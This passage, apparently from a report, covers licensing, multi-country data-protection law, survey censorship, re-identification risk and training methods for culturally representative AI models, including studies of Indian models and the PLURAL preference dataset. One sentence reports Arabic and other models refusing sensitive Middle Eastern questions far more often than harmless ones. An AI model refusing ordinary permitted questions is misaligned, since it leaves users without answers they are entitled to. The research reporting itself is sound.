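Restrictions can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. *AI's uncertain opportunity for Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) reports that African policymakers and technology leaders are seriously worried that African languages are missing from large language models. A study described in African Business' *Not lost in translation* (2026) found that only Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy always had support, while more than 98 percent of African languages had none. If a company has to negotiate a contract for a language with 50,000 speakers, it may leave the language out. Or it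 may use the Bible translation it already has, which would give the speakers a worse model and no more control.

This objection is strongest for ordinary language data. A recording of someone describing a market is useful to almost every developer and reveals little about the speaker's beliefs, so an open licence makes sense if the speaker understands the risk to her voice. The objection is much weaker for interviews about contraception, faith or politics. Such interviews can expose people to serious harm, and a company can't easily get them elsewhere, so a community licence gives the community more bargaining power.

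The family-planning team could therefore publish everyday Hausa sentences for anyone to use, while keeping its interviews and the women's judgements of replies under the control of a board that includes some of the women. A company that wanted the second collection would have to state how it would use the data, pay into a common fund and let the board test the model before release. Some companies would refuse, and their chatbots might give worse advice about contraception as a result. The board should be able to decide whether keeping these conditions justifies that risk, and to change its mind.

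## Collecting data lawfully in several countries

A board of contributors can decide who uses their answers, but only within the law of the country where they live, and a project in several countries must satisfy the laws of each. Suppose a team wants to ask 1,200 adults in each of Nigeria, Kenya, India, Brazil and Egypt the same 50 questions about religion, politics and family. It will also ask each person to write or dictate a reply to someone who wants advice, and plans to publish the results for training chatbots. The team starts in late 2026 with a partner organisation in each country.

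### The legal status of an answer

Data protection laws cover information about identifiable people. The answers the team collects fall under these laws from the start, because the team needs addresses and phone numbers to check that interviews took place. Most of these laws also have stricter rules for "sensitive" data.

Egypt's rules are the strictest of the five. Its *Law No. 151 of 2020* (2020) classes religious beliefs and political opinions as sensitive data. To collect such data, the team needs a licence or permit from the Personal Data Protection Center, the state regulator, and explicit written consent from each person, on paper or electronically. Anyone who handles sensitive data without consent or legal authority faces at least three months in prison, a fine of 500,000 to 5 million Egyptian pounds, or both. The detailed regulations took effect only on 2 November 2025, according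 to Digital Policy Alert's *Executive Regulations of the Personal Data Protection Law*. Organisations had until 1 November 2026 to comply, according to the *‘Wasl’ Newsletter* (2026) from Masaar, an Egyptian technology and law group.

A permit covers a temporary task of up to a year and is free for up to 25,000 records, so the team would probably pay no permit fee. The wait is a bigger problem. The law gives the regulator 90 days to decide once an application is complete, but the regulations allow 90 business days, or about 18 weeks, for applications from organisations. If the regulator doesn't reply in time, the application counts as refused. Masaar's *As the Compliance Deadline Nears* (2026) also finds differences between the law, the regulations and the regulator's own guidance.

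Nigeria's Data Protection Act (2023) also treats religious beliefs and political opinions as sensitive, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Nigeria’s New Data Protection Act, Explained* sets out. But it lets people consent orally, which suits interviews with people who can't read. The team must be able to prove consent, tell people beforehand that they can withdraw it, and make withdrawing as easy as consenting. If the project is likely to put people at high risk, the team must also assess the risk before starting.

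Kenya's Data Protection Act (2019) lists belief, conscience, marital status and family details as sensitive, but does not name political opinion. A Kenyan's answer about her marriage therefore clearly gets the stricter protection, while her view of the president gets it only if it counts as "belief" or "conscience". Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD (2018), lists religious conviction and political opinion as sensitive. For such data, it requires specific consent, set apart from the rest of the form, unless another legal ground applies.

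India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act (2023) has no special category for sensitive data, so it protects information about how a person votes no more strictly than other personal data. Most of the Act's duties are not yet binding, and Conventus Law reports that companies have until 13 May 2027 to comply. Until then, India's 2011 rules give stricter protection to some data, including health records, sexual orientation and biometrics, but not to religion or politics. The team should still treat all this information as sensitive in India, because a neighbour or employer can misuse it there as easily as anywhere else.

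### Research exemptions and consent

Research exemptions help less than their names suggest:

- In India, research and statistics are broadly exempt unless someone uses the results to make decisions about identifiable people, according to Hogan Lovells. Storyboard18's *Govt notifies final DPDP Rules* adds that researchers must meet a set of official standards.
- Nigeria allows researchers to reuse data collected for another purpose. But to process sensitive data for research without consent, they need the backing of a specific law.
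- Brazil lets a research body study sensitive data without consent if the data is indispensable, and requires it to anonymise the data where possible. The body must be public or non-profit and based in Brazil, so a foreign AI company does not qualify.
- Kenya exempts data used only for research, provided that the results do not identify anyone.
- Egypt exempts official statistics. Its rule for non-profit statistical or educational work still requires consent.

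A university survey could use several of these exemptions, but it would be harder to call the project research only if it published the answers for any company to train a commercial chatbot on. Egypt's regulations, unusually, mention AI training directly, but they only require developers to avoid harm and follow unnamed "principles recognized locally, regionally, and internationally". The team should therefore get consent in all five countries, and the consent should name AI training and publication.

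Using Egypt's written consent form everywhere could drive people away, though it would be simple. A Nigerian farmer who can't read may distrust a paper she must sign. Signed forms also create a list of everyone who answered questions about politics. The team should accept recorded oral consent where the law allows it, and store all proof of consent separately from the answers.

The team must also tell interviewees honestly who could see their data. In Egypt, four of the eleven seats on the regulator's board go to the defence and interior ministries, the intelligence service and the Administrative Control Authority, and the regulator's inspectors may examine an organisation's electronic records. An interviewer there could not guarantee that no official would ever see an interviewee's answers. The team can reduce the danger by deleting names and phone numbers as soon as it has checked the interviews,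 although it still has to keep proof of consent.

### Permission to ask

Some countries require researchers to have official permission as well as the respondent's consent. Kenya requires a research licence from its National Commission for Science, Technology and Innovation, and foreign researchers need a Kenyan partner institution. Nigeria has no equivalent licence for social surveys, but health research, which could include questions on contraception, needs ethics approval. India has no general permit either, though a charity that takes a foreign grant for the work needs registration or prior permission under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act.

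Brazil has a national system of ethics review. A 2016 resolution exempts opinion polls whose participants are not identified, but a 2024 law reorganised the system, so the Brazilian partner should check whether the exemption still applies. In an election year, such as 2026, pollsters must also register polls about elections or candidates with the electoral courts. That rule covers a question about a presidential candidate, but probably not one about whether religious leaders should influence voters.

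Egypt is the only one of the five countries where the team should expect officials to examine each question. The technical record in the World Values Survey's *WV5_Results* lists 16 questions that researchers left out of the 2008 survey of 3,051 Egyptians. The researchers said that some questions did not fit Egyptian traditions and ethics, and that the state statistics agency, CAPMAS, had refused to allow some. The record does not give the reason for each question.

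Ten of the 16 questions asked which groups people would not want as neighbours, including people of another religion, immigrants and homosexuals. Five of the other six covered confidence in the army, police, courts, government and parliament, according to the survey's standard numbering.

A decade later, the list of omitted questions was longer. The World Values Survey Association's *Survey Methodology Report* for Egypt gives the codes of 36, with a single explanation: "Sensitive for security reasons or for cultural reasons". It does not record whether officials refused them or the researchers left them out as a precaution. The master questionnaire shows that they include questions on corruption, army rule and whether homosexuality is justifiable. The homosexuality question is one of the ten used for the Inglehart-Welzel map, so nobody can use the standard formula to calculate Egypt's position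 from that round.

The same thing happened to the Arab Barometer, a survey network, in 2021 and 2022. Middle East Eye's *Egyptians prevented from answering questions on democracy in Arab World Survey* reports that Egyptians did not answer questions about democracy, about praying at dawn and reading the Quran daily, or about foreign leaders' policies. In Mauritania, officials wanted questions on racial discrimination "modified or removed". The network's director, Michael Robbins, said the network needed some form of state approval in every surveyed country except Lebanon and Tunisia, and that officials usually did not explain their refusals. Asked why researchers comply, he said, "We don’t want to put our teams in danger."

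Limits on what surveys can ask change over time. Benstead notes that after the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010, questionnaires in the region included questions that governments had previously censored. The Arab Barometer's *Egypt Report* gives the views of 1,225 people surveyed in September 2025 on Israel, the United States and China, so at least some questions about foreign powers were possible by then. The team should ask whether its own questions are allowed instead of relying on an old list of omissions.

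### How missing questions distort a dataset

Governments tend to block questions whose answers might embarrass them, so the gaps are not random. If the team built an index of trust in institutions by averaging whatever each country's respondents answered, the 2008 omissions would mean comparing Kenyans' trust in their army and courts with Egyptians' trust in newspapers and trade unions. Leaving Egypt out would avoid that error but leave the dataset with nobody from the Arab world.

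It makes more sense for the team to keep each question wherever they can ask it, and to publish a smaller set of questions common to all five countries for direct comparisons. Dropping a question everywhere because one country restricts it would also make the countries comparable, but it would let the most restrictive government decide what Brazilians and Nigerians may tell a model.

Statisticians routinely estimate missing survey answers. If a few Egyptians skip a question, their other answers and the replies of similar Egyptians give some idea of what they would have said. If no Egyptian was asked, the estimate has to rely on patterns in answers from other countries.

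Take the omitted question about neighbours of another religion. In 2008, 95.4 percent of Egyptians said religion was very important in their lives. Suppose that in the other four countries, 20 percent of people who say this would object to such a neighbour, as would 10 percent of everyone else. The estimate for Egypt is:

0.954 × 20% + 0.046 × 10% ≈ 19.5%

The result would be 19.5 percent whether the true figure among devout Egyptians was 5 or 40 percent, because the calculation uses no Egyptian answers to the question. Someone who mistook the 3,051 filled-in answers for real ones would calculate a margin of error of about ±1.4 points, even under simple random sampling. Filling in the answers with a language model has the same weakness, and a chatbot trained on them would learn another model's predictions about Egyptians.

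The team should leave gaps in the data unfilled and use separate codes for "not permitted", "left out by the team", "refused to answer" and "don't know". If officials allow only a softer wording of a question, answers to that version also need their own code, because they may not be comparable with those from other countries. Researchers who need an estimate can make one and state their assumptions.

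### Sending the answers abroad

Because the team plans to store everything on one cloud server, each national survey involves an international data transfer. Egypt's definition of a transfer includes storing data abroad or displaying it on a foreign colleague's screen. To transfer data from Egypt, the team needs people's consent and a second licence or permit that names the destination country, and the regulator must judge that country's data protection adequate. The law allows some exceptions, such as medical care and legal claims, but a values survey does not obviously fit any of them.

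Nigeria allows data to be transferred abroad if a law, contract or similar arrangement adequately protects it there. Otherwise, the team can rely on consent if it first explains the risks. Kenya requires both consent and confirmation of safeguards before sensitive data is processed abroad. Brazil accepts several routes, including specific consent to the transfer and contract clauses approved by its regulator.

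Storyboard18 reports that India's new rules, by contrast, permit transfers unless the government restricts them for particular foreign states or entities. None of the five countries generally requires survey answers to stay within its borders, but India and Kenya can require this for some kinds of data. The team therefore needs a way to move its files back to the country where they were collected if the rules change.

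### Copyright in what people write

A woman who writes 150 words of advice to a young wife probably owns the copyright in them, although ticking a box on a survey creates none. Her consent to the use of her personal data does not automatically license the text, so the form should ask for both consent and a licence, and say whether companies may copy, adapt and sell what she writes.

She may also include other people's work, such as a song lyric, a recent Bible translation or part of a pastor's sermon. Nigeria, Kenya and India allow some "fair dealing" with protected works for research, and Nigeria's Copyright Act (2022) refers to non-commercial research. These exceptions probably do not cover a public dataset for commercial chatbots. Proverbs usually have no individual owner, but a separate Kenyan law from 2016 protects communities' traditional knowledge and cultural expressions. Local reviewers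 should mark borrowed passages before release.

A team that means to use data lawfully can still fail to do so if its records are poor. *The Data We Don't See* (Noh, 2026) describes an audit of more than 1,800 training datasets that found the wrong kind of licence listed in over half of cases. The team should attach the permission to each text, so that if one reply turns out to contain a sermon it had no right to publish, it can still release the others.

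### Identifying someone without a name

Before release, the team will remove names and addresses, but the remaining details can still identify people. In a hypothetical district of 60,000 adults aged 18 to 77, 300 belong to a small faith. Half are women, and their ages are spread evenly. If the faith is equally rare nationally, a national sample of 1,200 people would include only about six members. The team therefore recruits 40 members from this district to learn what they think, and plans to publish each person's answers with some background details.

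| Details published | Members of the faith in the district who match | Share of the 40 with no match among the other 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Religion and district | 300 | 0% |
| Religion, district, sex and ten-year age band | 25 | 3% |
| Religion, district, sex and exact age | 2 or 3 | 72% |

The last column is calculated from the number of possible combinations of sex and age. Two sexes and 60 ages make 120 combinations. For any woman in the sample, each of the other 39 people has a 1 in 120 chance of sharing her sex and age, so the chance that none does is (119/120)³⁹, or about 0.72. With six age bands there are 12 combinations, and the chance that nobody else shares her sex and age band falls to (11/12)³⁹, or about 0.03.

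The danger depends on what a snooper knows. A neighbour who saw the interviewer visit a 43-year-old woman knows that she took part. If exact ages are public, he has a 72 percent chance of finding only one matching record, which would show him everything she said about God and the government. Someone who has only a list of the faith's members would usually have to guess between two or three people. But about three of the 40 match no one else among the 300 members, so he could identify those three with certainty.

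Age bands make this much harder, but they don't protect a group whose members all give the same answer. If every woman in her forties in the sample said she had stopped believing, the neighbour would learn that the 43-year-old had too, without knowing which record was hers. The written replies can also identify people, for example if one begins "As the only midwife in our village".

The team could hide the group by merging it into "other religions", but this might remove the information the group was recruited to provide. Suppose 80 percent of the 40 oppose a rule on religious schooling, compared with 30 percent of 360 people from other small faiths. The merged figure is (32 + 108) / 400, or 35 percent. A model trained on the merged data would learn that most members of small faiths accept the rule, even though most of this group oppose it.

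Another option is to publish totals with random noise added. In differential privacy, a common method, a number called ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's presence can affect what is published, and a smaller ε gives more protection. The typical error in a count is:

standard deviation = √2 / ε

With ε = 1 for a single question, the typical error is about 1.4 people, or 3.5 percentage points in a group of 40. If the team splits that ε equally among 50 questions, each gets ε = 0.02 and the typical error is about 71 people, more than the whole group. More advanced methods give smaller errors for the same protection, but no method can publish many precise facts about 40 people and also hide each of them.

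The team therefore needs more than one version of the data. A public file could list religion with a large region, or district without religion, with ages grouped into bands either way. The two versions must not share record numbers, and the team should check that nobody can match people across them by their answers. Approved researchers could study the detailed records on a secure computer and take away only results that a reviewer has checked. Members of the small faith should help decide what goes into each version, since they know better than the team what a hostile neighbour could guess. If someone could still identify them from the public file, the file remains personal data, and publishing it could break the law in several of the five countries.

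### Three ways to organise the project

The rules for the five countries compare as follows:

| Country | Status of religious and political answers | Permission to ask | Sending answers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Both sensitive; consent can be oral | No general permit; ethics approval for health research | Adequate protection, informed consent or another listed ground |
| Kenya | Belief sensitive; political opinion not named | Research licence | Consent and confirmed safeguards for sensitive data |
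| India | No special category; most duties apply from May 2027 | No general permit; rules on foreign grants | Allowed unless the government restricts it, once the new rules apply |
| Brazil | Both sensitive; specific consent or another legal ground | Ethics review, with an exemption for some opinion polls; election polls registered | Approved clauses, specific consent or another listed route |
| Egypt | Both sensitive; licence or permit and written consent | State approval, which can exclude questions | Consent and a licence or permit for the destination |

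The simplest design is one central dataset. A single group can check all 6,000 interviews the same way, compare countries easily and correct each mistake only once. But a single leak would expose people in all five countries, and the whole release might have to wait for Egypt's transfer permit. Courts in the country that hosts the server may also be able to demand the files.

With national datasets under shared standards, each partner keeps its own detailed records. All five use the same questions, codes for missing answers and rules for release, and only the less detailed public files cross borders. A delay in Cairo doesn't hold up work in Nairobi, and each partner can follow its own country's consent rules. The drawback is that this requires five secure systems, five sets of staff, and constant checking that the partners apply the standards in the same way.

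Storing data in the country where it was collected also does not protect people from their own government. An Egyptian who criticises the army in an answer may be at greater risk if that answer is stored in Cairo than in São Paulo, even though the transfer rules treat storage abroad as the risk. For questions this sensitive, the safest protection is to keep nothing that links an answer to a person.

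The third design trains the model where the data stays, which engineers call federated learning:

1. A coordinator sends every partner a copy of the same model.
2. Each partner trains its copy on local answers.
3. The partners send back the changes in the model's internal numbers, but not the answers.
4. The coordinator averages the changes, updates the model and repeats the process.

This lets a model learn from detailed records that nobody outside the country can read. But each partner needs computers powerful enough to train the model, and the coordinator can't look through the data to find out why the model has learned something strange. The weights used in step 4 also affect how much each country's answers count. If India supplied 6,000 records and the other countries 1,200 each, the usual weighting by number of records would give India 56 percent of the influence.

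Federated learning does not remove the legal problem either. Models can memorise distinctive passages, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from the model changes that partners send. The team would have to ask the Egyptian regulator whether sending those changes abroad counts as transferring personal data. Outside researchers would get a trained model but no dataset, so they could not check how people answered or use the answers for something else.

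This project would do best to start with national datasets under shared standards. The team can then publish useful data from countries that have given permission while it waits for the others, and partners with enough computing power can add federated training later. In Egypt, the team should begin with the questions officials allow. It should also publish a list of the questions they refused, if its Egyptian partner judges that publishing it is safe.

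## Training on the data when people disagree

Once the family-planning team has permission to use its data, it can start training a model. Experiments so far suggest that local training often changes a model's language more than its values, so a model trained on thousands of replies from Hausa-speaking women may still give advice those women don't recognise. Where the women disagree, the usual methods also tend to produce a model that gives only the most common view.

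### Indian models and Indian values

India is a good place to test local training because developers there have built many regional models. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six Indian models with six global ones on four tests. Overall, the Indian models matched India no better than the global models did.

| Test | Questions | Results for the Indian models |
|---|---|---|
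| Position on the Inglehart-Welzel map | 10 | All six were further from India than the United States is |
| Match with opinion polls | 94 on which Indians and Americans differ | Three leaned towards American opinion, three towards neither country |
| Knowledge of customs | 46 about India, 20 about the United States | All six did better on American customs |
| Judging manners in short scenarios | 29 set in India, others in the United States | 39% correct for India and 49% for the United States, with 33% expected by chance |

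These results come from plain English prompts. Asking in Hindi, or telling a model to answer as an average Indian, helped only a little.

Of the four Indian models that could be compared with the global models they came from, three scored lower on knowledge of Indian customs and one scored about 3 percentage points higher. The largest drop was in manners, where Sarvam-M scored 35 percent on the Indian scenarios and its French base model, Mistral, scored 61 percent. In one scenario, a guest passes the salt with her left hand, which many Indians consider rude. Mistral labeled this unacceptable, while Sarvam-M consistently labeled it acceptable.

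Another problem was that Sarvam-M answered the poll question about military rule more uniformly than either Indians or Americans did. It gave the answer "very bad" a probability of 98 percent, while 63 percent of Americans chose that answer. Some 53 percent of Indians said military rule would be a very good or somewhat good way to govern, compared with 17 percent of Americans.

The researchers also had 115 Indians write short pieces, such as an essay on a favourite food. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M, an Indian model. 92 percent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for a food or public figure were not Indian. When one participant chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue. Telling the model that the writer was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, but it still produced phrases such as "spices that tell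 a story". Essays written with Sarvam-M were slightly closer to unaided Indian writing than those written with GPT-4o.

This is good evidence about early regional models, but it doesn't show what local data could achieve in a stronger one. The Indian models had 7 to 24 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards, and two of them scored near chance on manners in both countries. Some question sets were also small. The comparison with base models used versions already trained to follow instructions, but developers often start regional training from versions without that training. Some of the losses may therefore reflect weaker instruction training rather than a loss of Indian knowledge.

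Newer tests had similar results. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* compared models, including regional ones and ones fine-tuned on cultural data, with people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Asking models to play a person from the country brought their answers closer to the human ones, but a random subset of local people still represented the whole sample much better than the models did. The models also tended to match adults under 45 more closely than older people. Specialising in Arabic did not prevent the refusals that Zahraei and colleagues found in their Middle Eastern and North African tests. ALLaM, an Arabic model, had the largest gap between its refusal rates on sensitive and harmless questions, at nearly 38 percentage points.

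### The culture funnel

Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the Indian models had too little Indian material to offset their Western pretraining. Nearly all of these models relied on instructions translated from English or on small local collections. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) offer the broader explanation that cultural content becomes scarcer after pretraining, when developers concentrate on skills such as mathematics. The team used a language model to label 5.6 million items from ten datasets, including one for each main stage of training.

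| Stage | Dataset | Items with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65% |
| Example answers | Dolci | 12% |
| Preference data | UltraFeedback | 18% |
| Reasoning examples | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

The share is higher in the preference data than in the example answers, so it does not fall steadily. Much of the overall drop comes from the choice of subjects. Mathematics makes up 42 percent of the labelled Dolci items and 89 percent of the reasoning examples. But the share also falls within subjects. In the humanities and arts, it falls from 88 percent in pretraining to 49 percent in the example answers and 36 percent in the preference data.

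Part of this drop may come from the method. The researchers labelled whole documents from pretraining but only the users' requests from later stages, and a long document is more likely to mention a place or a festival. "Cultural content" also includes a request to translate something into Brazilian Portuguese, so the percentages are a poor measure of values. Human reviewers often disagreed about which items were cultural.

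*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) cites the funnel as evidence that training data is the root cause of cultural misalignment. The funnel study, by Sahu and colleagues, shows that cultural content becomes scarce, but its experiments do not show that restoring it solves the problem. When the researchers further trained a small multilingual model on only the cultural items from a general dataset, its score on social norms rose by 0.2 points and its mathematics score fell by 5. Training on all the data with labels for culture, place and subject worked better. The score on norms was 8 points higher than after the same training without labels, although knowledge of everyday customs fell by 1 point.

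Developers can also avoid losing cultural content after pretraining by asking people for different material. A multilingual community wrote original requests for the Aya dataset, and 68 percent of the items had cultural content, a slightly higher share than in the pretraining text.

### Correcting a model or starting again

If Western assumptions enter during pretraining, a developer can try to correct an existing model or train a new one on different text. Correcting is attractive because the model can already reason and write. Those who favour training a new one argue that a small amount of local data added later can't outweigh trillions of words from elsewhere.

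In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) compared models whose developers had continued pretraining them on Japanese text with models trained on a large amount of Japanese from the start. They estimated the compute used to train each model by multiplying its number of parameters by its number of training tokens, then separated out the part used for Japanese.

Scores on Japanese versions of general tests, such as mathematics, rose with the total compute used in training. Scores on Japanese culture rose only with the compute used on Japanese text, whether that text came at the beginning or later. In both cases, each doubling of the relevant compute added roughly the same number of points. Takase and Honda conclude that correcting a model saves no compute when the goal is cultural knowledge, and that each language may need its own training compute.

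That conclusion is reasonable, but the same result favours correction for a team with little money. If a model learns as much about Japan from Japanese text in either case, the team loses nothing by starting with an existing model, and it gets that model's general skills without paying to train them. The trend also explains only 57 percent of the variation in cultural scores, and the models came from different developers, so they differed in more than the order of their training.

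Other results also favour local text but don't settle when to add it. On *MSQA* (2026), a test of local knowledge, a model oriented towards French answered 13.1 percent of questions correctly, while a general multilingual model of the same size answered 3.6 percent. For Indonesian and Tamil, *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) found that pretraining on machine-translated text and then on native text worked at least as well as using the same amount of native text alone. This could help languages with few web pages, but the study tested only language skills. The best selection of data may also depend on the model. In experiments with Arabic, Japanese and Chinese, *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026) found that a selection that improved one model's cultural performance could harm another's.

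None of these studies tests whether a model trained from the start on local text gives advice that local people would give. Krutrim-2, which an Indian company apparently pretrained from scratch, still leaned towards American opinion in the poll test. Building a model in India does not help if most of its text comes from elsewhere. The family-planning team can only afford to correct an open model, so it needs training examples that deal with values directly.

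### Turning survey answers into training examples

PLURAL is an attempt to produce such examples without recruiting new raters. Agarwal and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the Indian study, started from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They built the dataset in five steps:

1. They sorted the survey's questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 about what people should do or aim for. They dropped questions about facts and personal habits, such as whether elections are fair or how often someone attends religious services.
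2. They chose 20 countries and sampled 100 respondents from each, matching the country's mix of sex, age and education.
3. For each person and group of questions, they gave a language model the person's answers and background. It wrote five requests for advice, each with a reply the person would probably prefer and one the person would probably reject.
4. A language model expanded the short replies into the longer kind that chatbots give.
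5. For five of the countries, they used the examples to train a separate version of Llama 3.1.

In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents. The preferred reply advises against joining and suggests reporting the danger to the authorities. The survey respondent never saw this request, so the preference is a model's guess based on their survey answers.

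The researchers put the total at about 500,000 examples, although multiplying 2,000 people by 41 groups and five examples gives at most 410,000. Three models, from OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, wrote the examples, all in English. The researchers checked 50 examples by hand and found that 98 percent followed the person's survey answers. They also found errors, such as a scenario about a cannabis shop in Japan, where cannabis is illegal.

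To test whether national differences survived this process, the researchers trained a simple program to guess which of five countries a person came from. It was right 89.4 percent of the time using the original survey answers and 78.0 percent using the synthetic replies, compared with 20 percent by chance. Much of the difference between countries therefore remained. But the writing models were also given each person's background, so some of what the program detected could come from the models' general associations with a typical Indian or Zimbabwean.

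### How direct preference optimisation works

PLURAL's models learned from these pairs through direct preference optimisation. For each pair, the training program calculates how likely the model now is to write each reply, compared with its likelihood before training:

margin = β × [ln(new ÷ old likelihood of preferred reply) − ln(new ÷ old likelihood of rejected reply)]

It then converts the margin into a probability that a person would choose the preferred reply:

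p = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

Before training, the likelihoods are unchanged, so the margin is 0 and p is 0.5. The program adjusts the model to reduce the average of −ln(p) over all the pairs, which makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. A smaller β allows the model to move further from its starting point. PLURAL's main experiments used a β of 0.1.

The method can exaggerate a majority. Suppose a request has only two possible replies, one religious and one secular, and the model initially gives each equally often. If 60 percent of people prefer the religious reply, the average loss is lowest when p is 0.6, which requires a margin of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4055. With β at 0.1, the part in square brackets must reach about 4.055. The religious reply is then about 58 times as likely as the secular one (e^4.055), so the model gives it 98 percent of the time.

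With β at 1, the model would give the religious reply 60 percent of the time. Real training usually stops before the exact optimum, and real requests have countless possible replies, but the example shows how a modest majority in the data can lead the model to give the majority's reply almost every time.

### What PLURAL changed

The researchers tested their models with GLOBE, a separate study of about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. It scores each society on nine aspects of culture, such as assertiveness and respect for hierarchy. Each model answered 900 dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini scored the answers from 1 to 7. The error was the average distance between the model's scores and the target country's GLOBE scores.

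Training on PLURAL reduced the error by 15.7 percent for Japan and 27.7 percent for India, with Brazil, Malaysia and Zimbabwe in between. Just telling the original model the user's country reduced the error by no more than 6.3 percent. PLURAL also outperformed training on Community Alignment in India and Brazil, the only two countries where the researchers could compare them. In India, 5,000 examples based on survey answers reduced the error by 18.1 percent, compared with 7.0 percent for 5,000 based on invented Indian characters, so the survey answers contributed something that the writing models did not supply on their own.

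The remaining errors are large. The error for India fell from 1.304 to 0.943, but that is nearly twice the average distance between two of the five countries' own profiles, which is 0.494. Some of this error may arise because the managers filled in a questionnaire while the models wrote advice. The trained models also stayed close together, with an average distance of 0.089 between them, or about 18 percent of the distance between the real countries. Training on only the preferred replies, without the rejected ones, preserved up to 30 percent of that distance, so the training method accounts for part of the lost difference between countries.

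In a blind comparison with the original model, human evaluators chose the PLURAL model's reply as more typical of their country with a probability of 72 percent in India, 71 percent in Japan and 58 percent in Brazil, though the Brazilian result was not statistically significant. A total of 176 evaluators took part in this comparison and another with a model trained on Community Alignment. The researchers used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the improvement may be smaller on ordinary requests.

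Evaluators could also judge a reply typical of their society without preferring it themselves. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony, but added, "I personally place more importance on individual expression and human diversity." Evaluators were also asked which reply matched their own values, but the researchers did not report those results. The trial therefore shows that PLURAL made replies seem more Indian or Japanese to some people, but not whether those people would prefer them.

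Other methods also reduce variety. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small models on World Values Survey answers from several countries, then asked them to answer as particular people. After training, the models matched real answers better, by about 2 to 12 points out of 100, but their own answers became less varied. On a measure of how much answers differ among people from different countries, real people scored 37.9, while the models fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11. On many questions, a model could match real answers better by giving the most common answer or one near the middle, whoever it was supposed to be.

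### Five ways to handle a split

A developer who wants to keep minority views has to decide what the model should do with them. Suppose 70 percent of a country's people live in the north, where 80 percent want a religious reply to a message about a bereavement. The other 30 percent live in the south, where 20 percent do. Nationally, 62 percent want a religious reply (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20).

| Rule | People who get the reply they want | Who loses out |
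|---|---|---|
| One answer for all | 62% | Everyone who wants a secular reply |
| Answers drawn in proportion | About 53% on average | Everyone, some of the time |
| Answers set by region | 80% | Secular northerners and religious southerners |
| Answers set by the person | Up to 100% | People who state no preference, if the default is wrong for them |
| Several views in one reply | Depends on the reply | People who wanted one clear answer |

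Giving everyone the religious reply follows majority rule, which has a strong defence in social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into a decision. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that when there are only two options, majority rule is the only method that always responds to a change in votes and treats all voters and both options equally. But the theorem doesn't show that a chatbot needs a single answer. Unlike a country setting the speed limit on a road, a chatbot can give two mourners different replies.

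With three or more replies, there may be no majority winner. Suppose the replies suggest prayer, a counsellor or an aunt, and three equal groups rank them as follows:

- prayer, counsellor, aunt
- counsellor, aunt, prayer
- aunt, prayer, counsellor

Suppose two-thirds of people prefer a reply that recommends prayer to one that recommends a counsellor, two-thirds prefer the counsellor to an aunt, and two-thirds prefer the aunt to prayer. Direct preference optimisation in effect gives each reply a single score, and no set of scores can match all three majority preferences. Which reply scores highest may depend on which pairs the developer collected most often.

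Developers can also apply majority rule before training starts. *LKValues* (2026), a dataset of Sri Lankan values, kept only values that a majority of its survey respondents endorsed, and acknowledges that disagreements between subgroups may remain. This rule can exclude a value that 90 percent of a minority holds. If the minority is 15 percent of the population and 40 percent of everyone else shares the value, total support is 47.5 percent, just short of a majority.

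The other rules correspond to three kinds of pluralism that Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished in 2024 and Agarwal and colleagues summarise. A model can reproduce the spread of views in a population (distributional pluralism), adopt the views a user asks for (steerable pluralism) or include a range of views in each reply (Overton pluralism, named after the "Overton window" of acceptable opinions).

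Drawing answers in proportion means giving the religious reply 62 percent of the time and the secular one 38 percent of the time. The chance that a reply suits the person who receives it is 0.62² + 0.38², or about 53 percent. That is the lowest figure in the table, but someone who wants a secular reply gets one 38 percent of the time, compared with never under majority rule. Social choice theorists call this method random dictatorship, because it amounts to picking one person at random and following that person's wishes.

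Giving each view in proportion to how many people hold it suits a model that imitates survey respondents, because its answers should reflect a realistic mix of opinions. It is much worse for advice. A widow who asked for help twice could receive a prayer the first time and an explanation of the stages of grief the second. If a fifth of the population thought a husband may beat his wife, a model that followed the rule strictly would endorse this in a fifth of its replies on the subject.

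Setting answers by region, much as a federal system lets each region make its own rules, raises the share of satisfied people to 80 percent. The remaining 20 percent are secular northerners (14 percent of the country) and religious southerners (6 percent). The secular northerners would get the wrong answer under the national rule too, but the religious southerners would get the right one, so the more local system is worse for them. Smaller regions might help some of these people, but a secular woman in a devout village would still get her neighbours' answer.

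The 80 percent figure also holds only if the chatbot always identifies the user's region correctly. If it is right with probability a, the share of satisfied users is 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a). This is 74 percent at 90 percent accuracy and falls to 62 percent at 70 percent accuracy, no better than giving everyone the religious reply.

Chatbots already adjust some advice by group, whether or not their developers chose this. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that chatbots gave more collectivist advice when a user named a country or wrote in its language than when the user wrote in English without naming one. Claude's advice shifted further toward collectivism when the prompt was in the local language, while Gemini's replies in local languages tended to put more weight on personal autonomy. The same message can therefore get advice based on different values, depending on the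 chatbot.

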